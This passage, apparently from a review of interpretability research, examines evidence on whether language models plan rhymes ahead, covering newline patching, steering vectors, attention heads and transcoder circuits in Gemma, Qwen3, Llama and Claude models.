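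Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that good reconstruction cannot settle such claims either. The reconstructor can recover an activation from any text that identifies it, and a false account of what the activation does may identify it as well as a true one. If so, "a verse about a rabbit" and "a plan to end on rabbit" could lead to nearly the same vector, and the reconstruction score would not show which was true. A successful probe doesn't establish that the model has a plan either, and in both cases testing for one takes an intervention.

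### Editing the text to change the rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made one by editing the NLA's text. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then passed the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two resulting vectors, $\Delta$, gave them a direction for steering, which they added at the newline only:

$$\mathbf{h} \;\rightarrow\; \mathbf{h} + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

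At strengths $\alpha$ of 0.5 and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in about equal numbers, and one line read "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Some of the output was odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", and fewer than 80% of the lines ended in one of the two words. The researchers put the success rate at roughly half.

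The newline can influence the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but the experiment leaves some doubt about how the model normally uses it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation, which is a large change. The edit also replaced the carrots with cheese, and a line about cheese might lead to a mouse even if the newline carried only a topic. An edit that changed the planned words but not the food would help distinguish a planned rhyme from a topic.

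The researchers also tried replacing the newline's activation with the vector reconstructed from the edited text, scaled to the original length, but this had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6. They suggest that the plan may matter most at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or not survive the reconstruction well enough.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". The NLA for this test was trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning mechanism, so the choice of layer depended on the earlier work. But the replacement used no transcoder features, so it gives separate evidence that information at Haiku's newline can determine the rhyme.

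## Swapping activations between two poems in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3

Ma and Rui found that probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the newline. They then patched activations in the same three model families to test whether the models use that information.

### From "fright" to "fear"

One of their prompts has the first line "She felt a sudden sense of fright,", and its donor prompt ends the same line in "fear". Each patch replaces one vector of the residual stream, at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$:

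$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{fright}}_{\ell,i} \;\leftarrow\; \mathbf{h}^{\text{fear}}_{\ell,i}$$

The model then samples the rest of the second line. A line that rhymes with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear", counts as redirected.

Ma and Rui sampled 20 lines per pair of prompts at each layer and position. With $c_p$ redirected lines for pair $p$, the rate over their five pairs is

$$R_{\ell,i} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{p=1}^{5}\frac{c_p}{20}$$

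The other pairs end in doom and dread, bliss and joy, dark and night, and grief and pain. The words in each pair are close in meaning, so the swap changes the rhyme sound but barely changes the subject. A change of topic is therefore a less likely explanation here than it was for Claude Opus 4.6, where editing the plan from "rabbit" to "mouse" also replaced the carrots with cheese.

The layer of the patch matters as much as its position. In the first few layers, replacing the last word's vector is almost the same as retyping the word, so any model that can rhyme should rhyme with the new word. All the successful lines that Ma and Rui print come from last-word patches between layers 0 and 10, so they show that the method works but provide little evidence about planning. A patch at a later layer is more informative because the model may already have copied the original sound to other positions,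 and the patch can succeed only if the model still depends on the last word.

### The handoff in Gemma 3 27B

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word in early layers redirected the rhyme, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. The effect of patching the newline rose at the same point and peaked at 63% at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui call this crossover a handoff.

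The two curves together are stronger evidence than either alone. The newline result shows that inserted information can change the rhyme, but the model might not normally use the newline this way. The curve for the last word falls after about layer 30, where writing "fear" into that position no longer has much effect on the rhyme, so the network must already have taken the sound of "fright" from it. The newline is the likely source of the rhyme from then on, because it still holds that sound when unpatched and patching it changes the rhyme.

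In Gemma, patching the comma between the last word and the newline had almost no effect at any layer, so the rhyme information the model uses does not simply build up at every token after the cue.

No other model showed the handoff. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, patching the last word stayed effective across the layers while patching the newline did almost nothing. Ma and Rui also replaced the vectors at every layer of a position at once. These are some of the results, with 95% intervals in brackets:

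| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% (0–5) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% (53–72) | 7% (3–14) |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% (67–83) | 1% (0–5) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% (83–94) | 0% (0–4) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% (77–91) | 67% (57–75) |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% (70–86) | 0% (0–4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% (66–82) | 2% (1–7) |

The two rates for Gemma 3 27B add up to more than 100% because they come from separate experiments, and a patch at the last word also changes what the newline later copies from it. When only the newline is patched, the model can still take the original sound directly from the last word as it writes the second line. Maar and colleagues found evidence of this by blocking attention in the same model. Gemma still rhymed well when later tokens could attend to just one of these two positions, and did badly only when they could attend to neither.

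A low rate at the newline means little unless the model follows the patch at the last word. Qwen3 0.6B did so in only 1% of lines, perhaps because it seldom rhymes, so we can't use its result to locate a plan. The null results in Gemma 3 12B and the larger Llama and Qwen models are much more informative.

Ma and Rui write that Gemma 3 27B is the only model whose interval for the newline excludes zero, but in their table three Qwen3 models also do, each with a rate of 7% and an interval of 3% to 14%. These intervals are weak evidence of an effect, because some lines will end in the donor's rhyme by chance, and the intervals treat all 100 lines as independent although each prompt produced 20 of them.

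For the layer-by-layer results, Ma and Rui handled this dependence better by resampling whole pairs 10,000 times. But five pairs can produce only $\binom{9}{5} = 126$ different combinations, and the interval still depends on just five numbers, which ranged from 40% to 90% at layer 33. For Gemma 3 4B and 12B, where no newline patch succeeded, the same procedure gives an interval from zero to zero. This is too narrow, because even 100 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 4%.

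The difference between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is too large for these problems to explain. The 63% figure is a less reliable estimate for couplets in general, because it comes from five pairs at the layer with the highest rate.

Size alone doesn't explain the contrast either. Llama 3.1 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma 3 27B but doesn't show the handoff. Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme from the newline in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model that Ma and Rui did not test. A difference in architecture or training may matter, but neither group has identified one.

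### Encoded at the newline but not used

Ma and Rui's probes predicted the rhyme much better at the newline than at the next token in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. Replacing the newline's vectors at every layer replaces the information those probes used, along with anything else the model could use from that position when writing the second line. Yet the donor's rhyme appeared in only 1% of lines in Qwen3 and 2% in Llama 3.1.

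The intact copy of the rhyme sound at the last word could mask the newline's influence, but the last-word patches help to rule this out. If the newline copy strongly influenced the rhyme, late patches at the last word should have less effect, because the newline would still contain the original sound. Late patches do become less effective in Gemma 3 27B, but they still work in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B.

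When both the last word and the newline are available, the last word determines the rhyme in those models. The newline could still serve as a backup when the last word is unavailable. Blocking attention to the last word, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma, would test this.

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found a similar gap in a simpler setting, transformers that process sequences of balanced brackets, where researchers can compute each bracket's nesting depth exactly. Probes could read this depth, even on sequences unlike those in training, but removing the directions the probes used had almost no effect on the models' behaviour.

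Patching showed that the newline controls the rhyme in only one model, so the stronger probe signal in larger models is not evidence that they rely more on a plan stored at the newline.

A model that relies on the last word could still be planning, since it could use the sound of "fright" to shape the whole line without first copying that sound to the newline. Ma and Rui counted only the endings, so their results can't distinguish planning from improvising.

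### Five heads that carry the sound

Information about the rhyme must reach the newline token through attention. Each attention layer consists of several *heads*, each of which separately computes which tokens to read from. Ma and Rui searched layers 27 to 45 of Gemma 3 27B for the heads that move the rhyme information.

Replacing the output of one head at a time at the newline had no measurable effect. The researchers then ranked the heads by how strongly the newline attended to the last word, and replaced the outputs of the top $k$ at once with those from the donor run. The top three heads attended almost entirely to the last word, with weights of about 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95, but replacing all three outputs had almost no effect.

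Patching five heads produced the donor's rhyme in 46% of lines, and patching more, up to ten, made little difference. Three of the five are in layer 28 (heads 14, 15 and 29) and two are in layer 30 (heads 4 and 5). This fits the layer-by-layer patches, where control of the rhyme moved to the newline at around the same depth.

For comparison, Ma and Rui used the 63% they had obtained by replacing the newline's whole vector at the best single layer:

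$$\frac{46}{63} \approx 0.73$$

By this measure, five heads reproduce about three-quarters of the effect.

The jump between three heads and five is hard to interpret. Several heads may carry the same sound, so that the model keeps the original rhyme as long as enough of them remain unpatched. Or the fourth and fifth heads may carry much of the information, even though they attend less to the last word. Attention weights show which positions a head reads from, but not what information it passes on, so ranking heads by attention can't distinguish these explanations. Patching only the fourth and fifth heads would help.

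Ma and Rui then used *path patching*, which aims to change a single route through the network. They did this in two stages:

1. Run the "fright" prompt with only the last word's activations taken from the "fear" run, and record what each chosen head writes at the newline.
2. Run the "fright" prompt again with its last word intact, and insert the recorded outputs at the newline.

The second run therefore keeps "fright" at the end of the first line, while the chosen heads write to the newline as if it were "fear". With the same five heads, the rate was 57%:

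$$\frac{57}{63} \approx 0.90$$

Ma and Rui conclude that these heads carry nearly all of the rhyme information that the newline receives, which is probably too strong. They quote the highest rate, but the rate varied between 44% and 57% for sets of five to nine heads, or 70% to 90% of the reference. They acknowledge that the interval for the recovered share extends past 100% because there are so few pairs.

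It is also odd that the stricter method gave a higher rate (57%) than simple patching (46%). The two prompts differ only in their last word, so every difference at the newline must come from that word. If the first stage replaced the last word's activations at every layer, it would reproduce the donor run exactly from that word on, and the two methods would make the same change. The gap would then be sampling noise, which is plausible with 100 lines in each condition.

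The controls give better support for the choice of heads. Random sets of heads and a control set based on the comma never produced the donor's rhyme at any size. Replacing MLP outputs at the newline also had no effect, with an upper bound of 4%. MLPs could not have carried the sound to the newline, but this result suggests that their contributions alone aren't enough to change the rhyme either.

The rate fell to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen. Ma and Rui take the peak at five as evidence that they have found a small, specific mechanism. The rate could also have fallen because the additional heads carry other information that interferes with the rhyme. Either way, a few heads in two layers are enough to redirect about half the lines, though other sets might work as well.

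### Checking for damage and repeating the test with steering

Overwriting a vector could change a rhyme simply by disrupting the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, lists this among the main risks of patching, because patching can create internal states that the model would not normally reach. Using near-identical prompts reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a vector computed after "fear" is still combined with activations from a prompt containing "fright".

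Ma and Rui ran two controls for disruption at the last word in Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 27B. One replaced the vector with zeros, and the other replaced it with a vector from the same token position in an unrelated sentence about warm weather and singing birds. Both controls produced the donor's rhyme at rates near zero in every layer, while the real patch reached 90% in Qwen and 96% in Gemma on the "fright" and "fear" pair.

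The upper bounds for the controls reached 17%, which corresponds to about seven observed lines in 80. A few lines can therefore end in the donor's rhyme without any relevant information from the donor, which is another reason to be cautious about the 7% rates at the newline in Qwen3.

These controls cover only the last word, but the most important result is at the newline, so it would have been useful to repeat them there. Still, general damage at the newline would be unlikely to produce rhymes for "fear" in particular, and Ma and Rui saw no such effect when they patched random heads at that position.

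Ma and Rui also used steering to check the result on many more first lines. They built steering vectors as Maar and colleagues did, with the same factor of 1.5, from 100 lines for each of ten rhyme sounds, and tested them on 20 held-out lines for each pair of sounds. In Gemma 3 27B, steering at the last word lost its effect near layer 30, and steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 produced the target rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, steering worked at the last word but not at the newline.

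The agreement makes it unlikely that the handoff depends on something peculiar to the five pairs. Averaging over many lines removes much of the content specific to each line, and the factor of 1.5 makes the change larger than the usual difference between the two sounds. The higher rates therefore do not mean that the newline normally has more control than it appeared to have under patching. Both methods test only rhyming couplets, so they do not show whether Gemma 3 27B uses line breaks or similar positions to prepare other kinds of text.

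### The words already in the prompt

Ma and Rui introduce the task with a prompt that stops at the newline, but every prompt listed for the patching experiment also includes the first three words of the second line. The "fright" and "fear" prompts both continue with "and hoped that", and the others with "when suddenly they", "until they all", "and then she" and "as though the". If the models received the prompts in this form, they wrote only the rest of the line, which was three to six words in the printed examples, including the rhyme.

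The fixed words don't undermine the newline result, because tokens attend only backwards and the newline's activations are the same whether or not "and hoped that" follows. When a patch at the newline changes the rhyme, information that the network computed before the second line has affected its ending. The fixed words also prevent the patch from changing the rhyme by changing the line's first word, which the newline vector normally determines. The effect therefore has to reach the ending through later tokens that attend to the newline.

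Because the given words were the same in both runs, Ma and Rui could also patch positions after the newline. Replacing the activations at every layer at any of those positions never produced the donor's rhyme. The opening of the line therefore didn't hold a separate copy of the rhyme strong enough to change which rhyme the model wrote.

But the experiment provides less evidence about how a model composes a whole line. The prompt had already supplied the line's opening, so Gemma 3 27B could not choose one to suit the new rhyme. Ma and Rui also did not test whether the words the model wrote made the rhyme more likely. Their results support forward planning of a rhyme sound in this model, but don't show that it had chosen a particular word or used the sound to choose the words leading up to the rhyme.

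Other experiments let the model write the entire second line. Maar and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from the newline, and the rhyme still changed, so the effect in that model doesn't depend on a supplied opening. Jacopin also used prompts that ended at the newline and patched that token in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, but the rhyme changed in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the patch.

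## Steering the rhyme in 23 open models with average activation differences

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and let them write the whole second line. They tested most models both as a *base* version, trained only to predict text, and as an *instruction-tuned* version, trained further to follow requests.

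The method is cheap because it needs no transcoder. On the project's page at Manifund, a site where donors fund research and charitable projects, Maar puts the computing cost at roughly $600 to $800.

### Ten rhyme families

The ten rhyme families are -ing, -air, -ip, -oat, -ird, -ee, -ight, -ake, -ow and -it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines for each, and the researchers used 85 to build steering vectors and 20 for testing. If too many of a family's training lines ended in the same word, they replaced the whole set with five lines ending in each of 17 words. An average over lines that mostly end in "night" would reflect that word as much as the sound "-ight", and the balanced sets produced better vectors.

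Maar and colleagues steered between 20 pairs of rhyme families, such as from -ing to -air. Each family served twice as the starting point and twice as the target. They multiplied each difference in mean activations by 1.5. A factor of 1 often worked too, but they found 1.5 or 2 more consistent, which they attributed to error in the estimated direction.

The rates for each model and pair come from the layer and position where steering worked best. Picking the best of many settings favours those where chance helped. Each model completed each of the 20 test lines 50 times, giving 1,000 second lines per pair, which limits the role of chance. But because there were only 20 different first lines, the rates are less certain than 1,000 independent samples would make them.

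### Counting endings and regenerating them

The first measure is the share of steered lines that end in the target family $B$:

$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{p=1}^{20}\sum_{j=1}^{50} \mathbb{1}\left[\,\text{last word of line } (p,j) \in B\,\right]$$

The researchers compare this rate with how often the model rhymes correctly without steering. If the two rates are close, the vector works about as well as giving the model a first line that ends in $B$.

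The second measure tests the words before the rhyme. The researchers take a steered second line, delete its last word and also delete the first line, so that nothing in the text calls for a rhyme. The model then supplies a new last word $w$:

$$R_{A \to B} = \Pr\left[\,w \in B\,\right], \qquad w \sim p(\,\cdot \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1})$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}$ are the words that remain. The vector was added to a token in the first line, so it disappears along with that line. If the model still tends to choose a word from $B$, the remaining words must favour one.

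One of their examples starts with "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Without steering, Gemma 2 9B continued "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers then subtracted the average activation for lines rhyming with "sick" from the average for lines rhyming with "pain" and added the scaled result. The model now preferred to end the line with "sun and rain". (Neither sound is among the ten families in the main data.)

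The two versions differ after "enduring". Someone who saw only "And stood for years, enduring sun and" could easily guess "rain", but few people would guess "trick" after "enduring every". In this example, the words before the rhyme lead up to it much more clearly in the steered version than in the original.

Other unsteered continuations of the same line are worse, such as "a steadfast trick" and "a testament to stick". These suggest that the model had encoded the required sound but reached the end of the line without a sensible word for it. When the researchers steered the same prompt towards words like "more", using a vector built from probe weights, one line ended in "a testament to lore", so the same three words preceded both "stick" and "lore".

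In the main data, larger models rhymed more consistently than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models more consistently than base models. Steering produced the target rhyme family about as often as the models normally rhymed. It fell well short of that rate only in the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also the weakest at rhyming.

Regeneration from unsteered second lines also produced the right rhyme family more often than chance in every model. The researchers estimated chance from how often the other nine families came up. Each family counts as right for its own lines and wrong for the rest, so a common ending raises both the success rate and the chance estimate. The rates for steered lines were close to those for unsteered lines, and in Gemma 3 27B this also held for individual families.

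Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, starting from 1 billion parameters. That reading is generous for the smallest models. Their lines favour the right rhyme family more than chance would predict, but the researchers describe the effect as weaker in these models.

### How early the vector changes the line

Regeneration removes only the last word, so a high rate could come entirely from the word just before it. To see how early the rhyme affects the line, Maar and colleagues had each model read its own unsteered couplets twice, with and without the vector, and compared its predictions at every token of the second line. One measure is whether the most likely next token changes. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the whole distributions:

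$$D_j = \sum_{w} p_j(w)\,\log\frac{p_j(w)}{q_j(w)}$$

Here $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the probabilities at position $j$ without and with steering, respectively. The researchers count a value above 1 as a large change.

In one couplet, steering Gemma 3 27B from -ee to -ight changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all". The steered and unsteered distributions were still similar overall at that point. After a comma later in the line, both the most likely next word and the overall distribution changed. The new rhyme therefore had some influence from the second word onwards, and more later in the line.

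Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed changes at more positions, but the position of the first change varied much less with size. A change in the most likely word may mean little if two words were nearly tied. The base versions of Gemma 2 had unusually high divergences without scoring higher on the other measures, so a divergence of 1 doesn't mean the same thing in every model.

### Steering at the last word and at the newline

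Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, typically in the lower layers. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. In these models, it worked in the middle layers. The Gemma 3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui's patching results.

In those two models, newline steering was slightly less effective than last-word steering. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information about the original rhyme sound passes from the last word to the second line, bypassing the altered newline. Their attention-blocking experiment in Gemma 3 27B supports this, since the model could rhyme using either position alone. Regeneration was highest when it could use both.

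The condition with the last word blocked is more informative. The model could still rhyme, so the newline must have held enough information about the word's sound for the whole line. The block must also have let the newline attend to the last word, or that information could not have reached it.

### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues then investigated how the steered newline affects the second line in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. They added the vector at the newline in layer 27 and searched for attention heads that read from its direction. Head 3 in layer 30 (L30H3) and head 15 in layer 31 (L31H15) stood out.

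To measure the heads' contribution, the researchers picked points in the second line where steering strongly changed the prediction. They ran the model without the vector and replaced only the outputs of these two heads with their outputs under steering. The result is a difference in *logits*, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the brick couplet, it is the score of "sun" minus the score of "every":

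| Ending without steering / with steering | No steering | Steering | Two heads replaced | Effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| every trick / sun and rain | −2.60 | 5.48 | 4.61 | 89% |
| in vain / quite sick | −3.37 | 4.77 | 1.47 | 59% |
| where true joy will sing / bathed in golden light | −14.50 | 3.39 | 2.06 | 93% |
| day and the night / the ages they sing | −4.94 | 0.93 | −1.07 | 66% |

For the brick couplet, the recovered share is

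$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.60)}{5.48 - (-2.60)} = \frac{7.21}{8.08} \approx 0.89$$

A logit difference is the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. Without steering, "every" was about $e^{2.60} \approx 13$ times as likely as "sun". With steering, "sun" was about 240 times as likely as "every". Replacing only the two heads made "sun" about 100 times as likely as "every".

A high percentage can be misleading. In the last row, the two heads recovered 66% of the effect, but the difference stayed negative, so the model still preferred the original continuation.

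Throughout the second line, both heads attend only to the first line's last word and the newline. Their role differs from that of the five heads that Ma and Rui found in Gemma 3 27B, which carry information about the sound from the last word to the newline. The MLPs in layers 30 to 39 then turn the two heads' output into predictions of particular words, and patching those MLPs recovered almost the whole effect of steering.

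The heads attend to the end of the first line from every token, but they contribute much to the prediction only at certain points, usually late in the line. In the brick couplet, that point is three words before the end. The model therefore seems to use the rhyme sound mainly in the last few words, even though it is available throughout. This counts against improvisation, in which only the last word would depend on the rhyme, but the model is also far from composing the whole line around an ending.

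The evidence comes from four couplets, at points the researchers chose because steering had a large effect there. They also traced information they had inserted themselves. Disabling the two heads without steering would show how much Gemma 2 9B normally relies on them.

### A rhyme feature that switches off after the couplet

Maar and colleagues found a sparse-autoencoder feature for "-ight" words in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. It helps answer that question because it is active without any intervention. When they tested it on 100 couplets with "-ight" rhymes, it activated at the newline after the first line but not at the one after the second.

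In a couplet that rhymes "night" with "light", both newlines follow a word ending in "-ight", but the feature is active only on the first, where the next line has to rhyme. This is good evidence that the newline doesn't simply copy the sound of the word before it, since automatic copying should activate the feature on both. However, this is one feature for one rhyme family, and the second newline could encode the sound in another form.

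In Llama 3.1 8B, a similar feature in layer 25 responds to "-ight" words but not to the newline after them. At the newline, its activation is about the same as on words from other rhyme families. Newline steering doesn't work in Llama either, so the two models differ both in what their newline activations contain and in the effect of changing them.

The researchers also steered Gemma with this feature, using the line "In silence, the strongest hearts sometimes softly weep", which the model normally followed with a line ending in "keep". At the newline, they added the direction of the "-ight" feature minus that of a similar feature for words that rhyme with "deep". The second line then ended in the "-ight" family in 832 of 1,000 samples. The printed examples end in "night", "bright", "light" and "might", so the vector determined the rhyme sound without determining the specific word.

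### Light or night

When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "habit" instead, a different word with the same rhyme. Steering a model from one rhyme family to another doesn't test whether it has chosen a particular word within a family.

Maar and colleagues tested that choice with "light" and "night". Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 20 couplets for each word, whose first lines strongly suggested that word. The researchers had the model under test write 500 second lines for each first line, and kept only the handful of first lines per word for which it used the intended word at least 80% of the time. They used these lines to build a vector at the newline, and applied it after the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

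Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. With 500 samples per setting, these changes are unlikely to be noise, but they are smaller than the effects of steering between rhyme families. The researchers suggest that planning a specific word may emerge as models get larger and could work better in a model like Claude.

Two models and one test line are very little evidence for a trend with model size. The vectors also came from only a few first lines, which may have weakened them. The small number of lines probably isn't the whole explanation, since the most capable models could be steered between rhyme families with a vector from a few examples, or even a single pair.

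Even the 50-point change in Gemma 3 27B may come from changing the subject of the line rather than a planned rhyme word. A first line that strongly suggests "night" is likely to be about darkness, and one that suggests "light" is likely to be about brightness. Subtracting the averages cancels the shared sound but keeps this difference in subject. The vector could therefore make the model write about darkness, and the model would then choose "night" when it needed a rhyme for "tight". First lines that share a subject but lead to different rhyme words would give a better vector.

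The team's plan on Manifund was to run the full set of experiments with specific words as well. The published paper describes one such experiment and says that others like it gave similar results. In open models, the evidence that a vector at the newline can set the rhyme sound is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can set the specific word.

### Has steering changed the plan or the cue?

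A more basic objection applies to steering at the last word, the only position where steering works well in most of the models. The vector may only change the cue, "brick", that the model later attends to. If so, the rhyme would change just as easily in a model that doesn't plan ahead.

Changing an early position can predictably change a later word even if the early position holds no planning representation, contrary to what Maar and colleagues argue. For example, replacing "brick" with "train" in the prompt would predictably change the ending written by a model that can rhyme, but the word "brick" is not a plan. Their definition of forward planning is broad enough to cover it, however, because "brick" has the sound of the coming rhyme.

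They do rule out a cruder form of the objection, that the vector might just swap one token for another because all the words in a rhyme family end in the same token. Between 51% and 72% of the rhyme words, depending on the model family, are single tokens, and the words that models split often end in different tokens. Restricting the test to first lines whose last word is a single token in every model made little difference.

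The regeneration results are the paper's main evidence against improvisation. A model that improvises writes everything before the last word without regard to the rhyme, so changing the cue wouldn't change those words. With the first line removed, they would then favour the new rhyme family no more than chance. Instead, they favoured it about as much as normal lines favour their own rhyme, which pure improvisation can't explain.

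But regeneration doesn't show that the model stored a plan at the end of the first line. A model could attend to the altered "brick" at every step and choose words that fit its sound. It would then be using the rhyme before the end of the line, which is more than improvisation, but it would have stored only the cue in advance. Ma and Rui's patching suggests that most models work from the last word in this way.

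The vector may also carry meaning as well as sound. "Night", "light", "bright" and "sight" are related in meaning, so the average of lines ending in them probably leans towards light and vision. Steering towards this family could produce "bathed in a golden" because the model is writing about light, and the ending would still count as a success under regeneration. Families such as -ip, with words like "ship", "trip" and "lip", have much less meaning in common, so they are better evidence. A stricter test would steer between words that match in meaning but not in sound, like the pairs Ma and Rui used for patching.

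The objection is weaker for steering at the newline, because the vector leaves the last word untouched. Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B changed their rhyme although the original cue was still present, and their regeneration rates were similar to those for last-word steering. These two models must use rhyme information stored away from the cue. For the other models, the results show only that the rhyme sound shapes the end of the line. Even this is disputed for Qwen3, where Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines did not favour the new rhyme over the old lines.

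Maar and colleagues also ran a small experiment outside poetry. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and started the answer with "Now there", so the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before giving the number. Adding a vector for the answer "1" at the question mark made the model write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. As a further control, the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead of adding the vector, and the model never answered "1", so the vector must have affected the number directly and not just through the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question. Across the test questions, it changed the number from 3 to 1 in only 9% of cases.

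### Jacopin's repeat and the size of the vectors

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin repeated the steering on Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the share of rhyming lines fell from 60% to 30%. Six lines stopped rhyming and none started, so the percentages imply a sample of 20 lines. If steering had no effect, the probability of all six changes going the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^6 \approx 0.03$.

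This fall in rhyming is a weaker finding than the main result of Maar and colleagues, though Jacopin takes it as a reproduction. Maar and colleagues counted lines that ended in the *new* rhyme family, whereas a fall in rhyming shows only that the vector disturbed the old rhyme, which a random vector might also do. The protocol also differs, although Jacopin describes it as an exact copy. Jacopin fixes the layer at 80% of the model's depth and steers at the last token of the prompt, while Maar and colleagues searched for the best layer and position. In Llama models, they found that steering worked best at the last word, in earlier layers.

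In Gemma 2 2B, rhyming instead rose by 20 percentage points with a multiplier of 1. Jacopin points out that the vectors had very different lengths before scaling: 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. The longest is 29 times the shortest, though Jacopin calls this a tenfold range. Multiplying all of them by 1.5 therefore changes the models' activations by very different amounts, which makes it hard to compare how steerable the models are.

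The raw lengths don't settle this, because models also differ in the size of their activations. The relevant quantity is the change relative to the activation it modifies:

$$\frac{m\,\lVert \bar{\mathbf{x}}_B - \bar{\mathbf{x}}_A \rVert}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

A vector of length 116 could be a small change in one model, while a vector of length 4 could be a large change in another. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem by setting their steering strength as a fraction of the activation's length. Average activation differences are larger when the activations are larger, so they already adjust to the model to some extent. Jacopin also matched the vectors' scaled lengths across models and still saw opposite effects, so raw size can't be the only reason the models differ.

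The concern applies most to rankings of models by steering success, and less to the contrast between the last word and the newline within one model. If a newline holds little rhyme information, the average activations for two rhyme families will be close together there, and the vector will be short. Weak steering is then expected and isn't a fault of the scaling.

Jacopin had tried a similar method before, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, testing vectors for 120 pairs of rhyme groups in Gemma 2 2B at seven strengths with three samples each. None of the 2,520 attempts produced the target word. The first version of the paper concluded from this failure and those of five other methods that only a cross-layer transcoder could reveal the plan. The July 2026 revision limits that claim to the six methods tested and cites Maar and colleagues' results.

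The two findings are compatible. Jacopin added the vector right before the rhyme, when the line was almost finished, and counted only one particular word as a success. Maar and colleagues added theirs at the end of the first line, before the model began the second, and accepted any word with the right sound.

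## Tracing rhyme circuits in Qwen3 with open transcoders

Patching shows that the larger Qwen3 models take the rhyme from the last word of the first line, but it doesn't show when they start to use it. Hanna and Ameisen investigated the timing with attribution graphs, the method used for the original finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They studied five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger ones, they found a circuit that retrieves the rhyme sound late in the second line, but little evidence that the models prepare for the rhyme in the words before it.

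### An open version of the original method

The Qwen3 experiments used circuit-tracer, an open-source library that computes and displays attribution graphs and lets researchers change the activations of individual features. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it as Anthropic Fellows, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors. Lindsey and Ameisen had worked on the Claude study, so the Qwen3 experiments come from people close to the original result. But other researchers can repeat them, because the models, transcoders and code are public and the experiments take about a day on one large GPU.

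The library also made it practical to study bigger models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) report in *circuit-tracer* that the largest model in earlier open-source work of this kind had 2 billion parameters, while theirs had 14 billion.

The library has *per-layer transcoders* for Qwen3, in which each feature writes to the output of a single MLP. They are easier to train than a cross-layer transcoder like the one used for Claude, but they give less compact graphs. A joint study introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath found that cross-layer transcoders generally did better on GPT-2, though not dramatically.

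Hanna and colleagues warn that these graphs, like Anthropic's, often miss features that control where a model attends. The proposed circuit depends on the model attending to the right word at the right time, so Hanna and Ameisen had to test that part by intervening.

### 985 first lines

Qwen3 32B wrote 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as coming of age and wildlife. The paper mentions five samples per topic prompt, which would give only 215 lines, so its description of the sampling must be incomplete. A model is less likely to have memorised a couplet if the first line is new. Each model then had to write only the second line, taking the most likely token at every step.

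Qwen3 14B rhymed about 60% of the time, or about 80% when Hanna and Ameisen also accepted words that share only a vowel, such as "craze" and "page". After "Two hearts entwined where vows take root", the 14B model wrote "A love that grows in tender fruit", while the 0.6B model wrote "And where the stars are born, they sing". But the 14B model did worse than the 4B and 8B models after a line ending in "emerald trees". It ended on "decreases", while they both ended on "breeze".

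For each model, the researchers traced up to 100 couplets in which it had rhymed, working back from the rhyme word.

### How "stayed" leads to "laid"

One of the couplets from Qwen3 14B begins "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and continues "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". Its graph, together with the later interventions, suggests this sequence:

1. At the end of the first line, features for the sound "-ayed" are active, along with features that mark the end of a line of verse.
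2. The model starts the second line with little planning.
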